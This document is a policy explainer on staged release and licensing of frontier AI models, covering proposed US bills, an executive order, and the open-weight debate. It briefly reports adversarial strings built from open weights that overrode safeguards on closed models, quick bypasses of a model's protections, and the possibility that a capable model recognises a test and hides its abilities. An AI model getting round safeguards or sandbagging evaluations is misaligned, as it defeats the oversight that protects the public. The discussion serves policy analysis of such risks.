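The leading companies' proposals differed on whether anyone should be able to overrule a company's decision to release a model. OpenAI's 2026 policy framework provided for an evaluator that could examine a model but not block its release, while Anthropic's framework allowed the government to block or reverse a release.

Anthropic later circulated a draft bill in Congress that seems to have been weaker. In October, New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026) reported a spokesperson's statement that the bill would require developers to test their most powerful models, publish the findings, submit the models to independent evaluation and maintain strong security. Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the leaked draft would arguably make it even harder legally to stop the release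 of a dangerous model.

By early December, members of Congress had proposed three major bills on frontier AI. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The table follows the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| Bill | Who evaluates models | Government's role in a release |
| --- | --- | --- |
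| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | Must approve a model before its release |
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Representative Lori Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | Can block dangerous models, but sets no binding federal safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft (Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Sets safety standards and can block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous |

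Only the MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system, in which a model stays unreleased until the government approves it. If the government only has the power to block a release, the release goes ahead unless officials intervene in time, which matters when the regulator is slow or unsure.

A regulator therefore needs enough staff under either system. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST, 2026) made this point in comments on *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a policy blueprint that relied on the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed U.S. AI Safety Institute. IST argued that the gate would be effective only if CAISI had the people and tools to keep up with every frontier release. The blueprint also assumed that a new industry of private assessors would emerge. IST thought that, with only about five frontier developers, the government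 might do the assessments faster and more independently itself.

The SAFE AI Act would have the government itself test developers' models before the developers' own staff use them and again before external deployment. The act would also let CAISI require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow, so the government could influence when the next model appears as well as who may use the current one. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most other measures would take 18 months to start, nearly nine times as long as Anthropic took to go from Project Glasswing to a public model.

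None of the three bills had become law by 4 December, and only the SAFE AI Act had a Republican sponsor. As Hashim and colleagues describe them, the bills mainly address whether a model may be released or used at all. A regulator with the power to refuse could still approve a model for a small group first and ask for more evidence before allowing wider use.

Other proposals in Congress addressed some of the same issues. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted to let the federal government block unsafe models and to impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, in a draft that would also override state AI laws. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend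 or shut them down (Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026).

### Government influence without a licensing law

Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, developers may voluntarily give the government access to new models for up to 30 days. The government and the developer jointly choose the trusted partners. The order explicitly disclaims any mandatory licensing.

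This is closer to staged deployment than a simple licence is, because it includes a group of early users whom the government helps select. But the 30-day time limit does not test whether the model is safe.

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 the same month suggests that officials can have a lot of influence under a voluntary arrangement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government was approving access customer by customer. The White House denied that it approves releases.

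Both statements could be true if officials decided which customers could use the model early but not whether OpenAI could release it to everyone. This distinction would matter little to a company waiting for access, though. Altman's remark is good evidence of how OpenAI understood the arrangement, but it does not establish what would have happened if OpenAI had given a customer access without approval.

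The government had already shown that month, with its directive on Claude Fable 5, that it could reverse a release. A developer that saw this may feel pressure to comply with a request from officials, even if the law allows it to refuse.

Another framework followed in August. In October the White House unveiled its Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). That month, New Vision still described US policy as based mainly on voluntary pledges and executive orders. By December, however, Hashim and colleagues wrote that the MONITOR Act's requirement for prior approval would in effect formalise what the administration was already doing.

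The Force has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. An auditor could tell a developer that its evidence was too weak to justify the next stage, but the developer could still go ahead unless the auditor had a veto or an official was willing to act on the advice.

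## What do open-source advocates and other critics object to?

The arrangements described so far work only if someone can restrict a model after its release. A developer that publishes its weights gives up that ability, so requiring access to stay reversible rules out open release. Supporters of open-weight models object to this most, but staging has other critics, including some who think it does too little.

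### Published weights cannot be recalled

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) responded to the licensing proposal from Anderljung and colleagues by comparing a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, because nobody can guarantee that people will never use it to cause harm. A developer can offer that guarantee only by limiting users to a narrow service instead of giving them access to the model itself. An open-weight model can never meet that standard, even if it was trained exactly like an approved closed model, because anyone can fine-tune it. A rule that developers must show a model is safe before opening it would therefore ban open frontier models in practice.

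Howard thought this would make people less safe, because most people would use a powerful model to create and protect things, and many independent experts would find more threats than a few company employees could. He preferred holding people liable for harmful uses, requiring checks when somebody connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and securing dangerous equipment such as DNA printers.

Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, from the same year, has more than 1,800 signatories, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the journalist Maria Ressa. They accepted that open models carry risks, but said that proprietary models do too and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. They also said they disagreed among themselves about how developers should release open models. The statement defends openness in general, so someone could sign it and still want developers to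 delay releasing the weights of the most capable models.

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) agreed with Howard about the facts but drew the opposite conclusion in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. A model's safe behaviour in a restricted setting is weak evidence of how it will behave once people can remove its safeguards, and an open release cannot be undone. They thought some models would soon be too dangerous to release openly.

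Much of the disagreement is about whether experience with open-source software applies to AI models. Publishing source code usually helps defenders more than attackers, because attackers would probably have found the flaws anyway, and developers can fix most flaws completely and send out the fix automatically. Seger and colleagues argued that AI models differ on each point. Researchers often don't know why a model misbehaves, so their fixes are partial, and a safety update usually removes something the model could do, which gives some users a reason to refuse it. Publishing one model can also help attackers target others. Researchers used the weights of two open models to generate strings of characters that overrode safeguards, and the same strings worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

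Seger and colleagues called their conclusion about the balance between attackers and defenders tentative, because that balance varies with the model and its use. They said only that some models should stay closed "at least initially", and listed staged release among the alternatives. On this view, publishing the weights is the last stage, which a model may reach once safeguards and society's defences have improved.

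That answers part of Howard's objection, but an API trial shows how the model behaves with its safeguards on, when the developer needs to know what people could do after fine-tuning it. Testers can find out some of this by fine-tuning the model themselves before publication. It is harder to decide when "initially" ends. Howard is right that the rule is a ban if the developer must show that nobody could ever misuse the model, but some open releases will pass if the developer only has to show that the model adds little to what people can already do.

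### Marginal risk, and the models that follow

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) agrees that open release is irreversible, but argues that the case for restricting a model should rest on its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what people could already do without it. For example, a language model may give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but that information is also available on the internet. The paper's 25 authors included academics from Princeton and Stanford and staff of Meta, Mozilla and Hugging Face.

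Their test has six steps, which they applied to two kinds of misuse.

| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Fake sexual images of real people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identify the threat | Hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups alter pictures of people they know or of public figures |
| Existing risk | Attackers already have automated tools | Photoshop and face-swapping tools; one bot had produced over 100,000 images of women |
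| Existing defences | Layers of security, rewards for reporting flaws | Platforms remove known images |
| Evidence of marginal risk | Low: no known case of attackers succeeding with an open model | Considerable: users can fine-tune a model on one person, and non-experts can then use it |
| Ease of new defences | AI helps defenders find flaws too | Hard: the models run on phones and laptops |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | Defenders will keep better access to the best tools | People will go on misusing models already published |

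Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis of risk incomplete in six. They said those studies couldn't by themselves show that open models had increased the risk, though they did not call the studies wrong. They admitted that their test does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot account for risks nobody has thought of, so it cannot settle whether to release a model.

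Anderljung and colleagues also assessed risk relative to what is already available, so the two sides agree more on principle than their conclusions suggest. They differ more about who has to produce the evidence and what should happen while it is missing. This evidence is often missing because, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools.

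The low rating for software flaws dates from February 2024 and needs revisiting. Lee (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 could write working attacks on a widely used browser before users had received the fixes. The rating also depended on the assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. A restricted first stage such as Project Glasswing is one way to give them that access, so the marginal-risk test can support staging as well as count against it.

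In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026), who defends open models, re-examined his own prediction. A few weeks earlier he had written that if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Claude Mythos Preview in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He judged that GLM 5.3 had reached a similar level, and more than a month after its release he saw little public evidence of unusual harm. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which some people called "Black October". Lambert largely stood by his view, noting that finding an exploit is only one step in an attack, but said he was nervous and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. A couple of months is a short time to judge, and disclosures can rise because defenders are looking harder.

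The benefit of a stage depends partly on how quickly open-weight models catch up. Raschka (2026) measured the lag in overall ability among publicly available models in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when its weights were released, and several other flagship releases were roughly two to six months behind at launch.

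The lag in cyber capability seems to be longer. In October, Barry compared models for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had put the lag at four to seven months for two slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. These figures are for typical test scores, and a model could be closer or further behind on the skill that worries a regulator.

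According to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, AISI sees the gap between closed and open models as a window in which defenders with the best closed models can prepare. Project Glasswing shows how a deployment stage fits into this window. It gave defenders Mythos Preview from 7 April, and Kimi K3.1 Pro became available for download 211 days later, on 4 November. On Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro has a higher overall score than Claude Fable 5, the public model in the same class as Mythos Preview.

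Staging probably did little to change that November date. If Anthropic had released its model to everyone in April, defenders would still have had about seven months before the public could download something comparable without enforceable safeguards. For the 63 days until Fable 5's release, staging kept attackers from using the closed model at all, whereas a general release would have let them try to get around its safeguards. Once comparable weights are public, restricting the closed model protects very little, so the last five months of a 12-month monitoring period would have been largely wasted.

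The lag limits how long a stage is worth having, but a short one can still be useful. The marginal-risk standard also has a weakness when developers apply it one release at a time, because each release raises the baseline for the next. Each developer can truthfully say that its model adds little risk beyond the last one, but after ten releases the total increase could be large.

### Licences, early access and the power of large firms

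Howard also worried about the concentration of power. People with the full model can fine-tune it, study it and use it to build the next one, while everyone else gets a limited service. Licensing would widen the gap, since a newcomer would need permission to build anything as good as the leading models. He warned that the licensing board could become "potentially the most powerful group in the world".

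Mark Surman of Mozilla similarly told the US Senate that restrictive licensing would make a few dominant companies the gatekeepers of AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, suggested that the companies' lobbying for licences was itself a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulator. If the lobbying succeeded, companies could dismiss their critics as outsiders who didn't understand the technology.

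Staging can concentrate power even without a licence. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) argued that a company controlling access to the frontier can start to see itself as the technology's governor. He accepted that many of the people in charge are thoughtful, but wrote that "good intentions are not a governance system". Early-access lists also tend to favour large firms, with good reason, because these firms maintain the software most people depend on. Apple, Google and Microsoft were sensible partners for Glasswing, but they also got a powerful general-purpose model two months before smaller competitors.

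Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged the risk of regulatory capture and proposed to limit it through narrow licensing and well-staffed regulators. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal legislation from August 2026, has more specific protections. It would cover only developers that have begun or completed a training run of at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Private assessors would receive their fees through a fund run by the regulator, could earn only a limited share of their revenue from any one developer, and would have to rotate. ARI would also restrict job moves between the assessors, the government and the companies.

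These measures would spare small developers and make assessors less dependent on the firms they examine. They would not stop large companies from lobbying legislators, and they would not help a start-up waiting for access while its rivals use a better model. Developers could reduce the second problem by publishing their criteria for early access and taking applications. Seger and colleagues also proposed special access for researchers and auditors, though that helps people who study a model more than people who compete with its owner.

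The argument about power partly conflicts with the one about lag. If anyone can download a comparable model within months, early access gives a real but brief advantage, but if that advantage lasts for years, restrictions are less futile than critics say. Critics can make both arguments against a licensing law, because it could stop open-weight developers from catching up. It is harder to make both against a company that delays its own release by two months and does not restrict its competitors. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington considered a ban but decided against it, so those competitors remain free to publish for now.

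### When the government chooses the users

Executive Order 14409 created a further problem by involving officials in the choice of trusted partners. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu pointed out that there are no public criteria for becoming one. An excluded company cannot tell whether it failed a security test, was overlooked, or lacked the right connections.

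Liu also criticised how the government decides which models the process covers. The order creates a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and makes the final decision on whether a model meets it. Nobody outside has the access and expertise to catch a mistake.

ARI also complained that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". It gave no examples with the claim, and the White House had already denied, after OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, that it approves releases at all. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and the lack of published rules makes them difficult for anyone else to check.

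The practice does have a security rationale. A model that is good at cyberattacks is most valuable to operators of critical infrastructure if they get it before attackers do. Officials may also know about threats or foreign connections that a developer cannot discover. Publishing the benchmark could show adversaries what the government can detect, and a developer might train its model to do well on the benchmark.

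Those reasons justify a secret test much better than they justify secret criteria for partners. A rule that operators of large power grids qualify, for example, would reveal very little to an enemy. Liu proposed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, in consultation with the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency, publish criteria based on what an organisation does. Federally funded research centres with security clearances would assess the classified standards, and government agencies would still make the final decisions. This would take more time and money, but the centres already work for the agencies involved and don't depend on AI developers for funding.

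ARI wanted similar limits on the power to halt a release. Only senior officials in offices named by law could issue an emergency order, which would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. These limits would protect developers from arbitrary bans, but they would not help a hospital or small security firm left off the list of early users, which would have no order to challenge. Published criteria for choosing early users would at least give it a basis for objecting, although officials would still need discretion in cases involving secret intelligence.

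### Staging as the wrong tool

In 2024 the AI safety researcher Zach Stein-Perlman argued that staging was less important than most other things people might ask of AI companies. He said new models rarely improved much on existing ones, so there was little reason to introduce them gradually. And if a company tested well for dangerous capabilities, left a margin for error, made its safeguards hard to bypass and monitored for misuse, he thought a slow release would add almost nothing.

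However, he didn't think any company was yet doing all those things well, and he expected staging to become more important once fairly small advances could enable catastrophic misuse. He tentatively advised releasing frontier models at first without fine-tuning or powerful scaffolding (software that lets a model plan and use tools), or offering those features only to trusted or closely monitored users.

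By 2026 the jumps in cyber capability were no longer small. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's estimates of how fast models were progressing to longer cyber tasks, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of tasks models could complete doubled every 8 months, and in February 2026 every 4.7 months. Fast growth can come from many small improvements, but in April, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest gains AISI had seen since it began testing, according to The Decoder.

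The other safeguards were also too weak to make staging unnecessary. Researchers got around some of Fable 5's protections within days of its release, even if the practical danger was small. By Stein-Perlman's own test, the case for staging cyber-capable models is much stronger than in 2024. His argument still applies to the many releases that add little capability in any dangerous area, for which a compulsory stage would mostly cause delay.

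In *Why we should regulate AI before development*, published by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, David Janků called testing before deployment necessary but insufficient. Dangerous abilities may appear only after release, when people fine-tune a model or connect it to tools. A capable model might recognise a test and hide what it can do. Thieves could steal a dangerous model that its developer never meant to release, and competition pushes companies to cut corners. Some future models may also keep learning after deployment, which would make earlier tests outdated.

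Several of these concerns support staging, because a developer that widens access slowly has a chance to notice abilities that its tests missed. Theft and harm from a model's use inside the company don't support it in the same way, since both can happen before anyone outside the company has access.

Janků wanted governments to define which systems are too risky to build and to require safety guarantees before development starts. But nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, so a regulator would have to rely on rough indicators, such as the computing power a developer plans to use, or ban a whole type of system, such as agents that make long-term plans. Either approach could stop harmless models and miss dangerous ones.

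Howard argues the opposite, that developing a model cannot be harmful because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. But developers' own staff use models before release, so even a law that regulated only use would have to apply inside the company. Requiring tests before staff can use a model is a compromise between the two positions. It catches some of the harm that deployment checks miss and gives the regulator a model to examine, but it comes too late to stop anyone from building the model.
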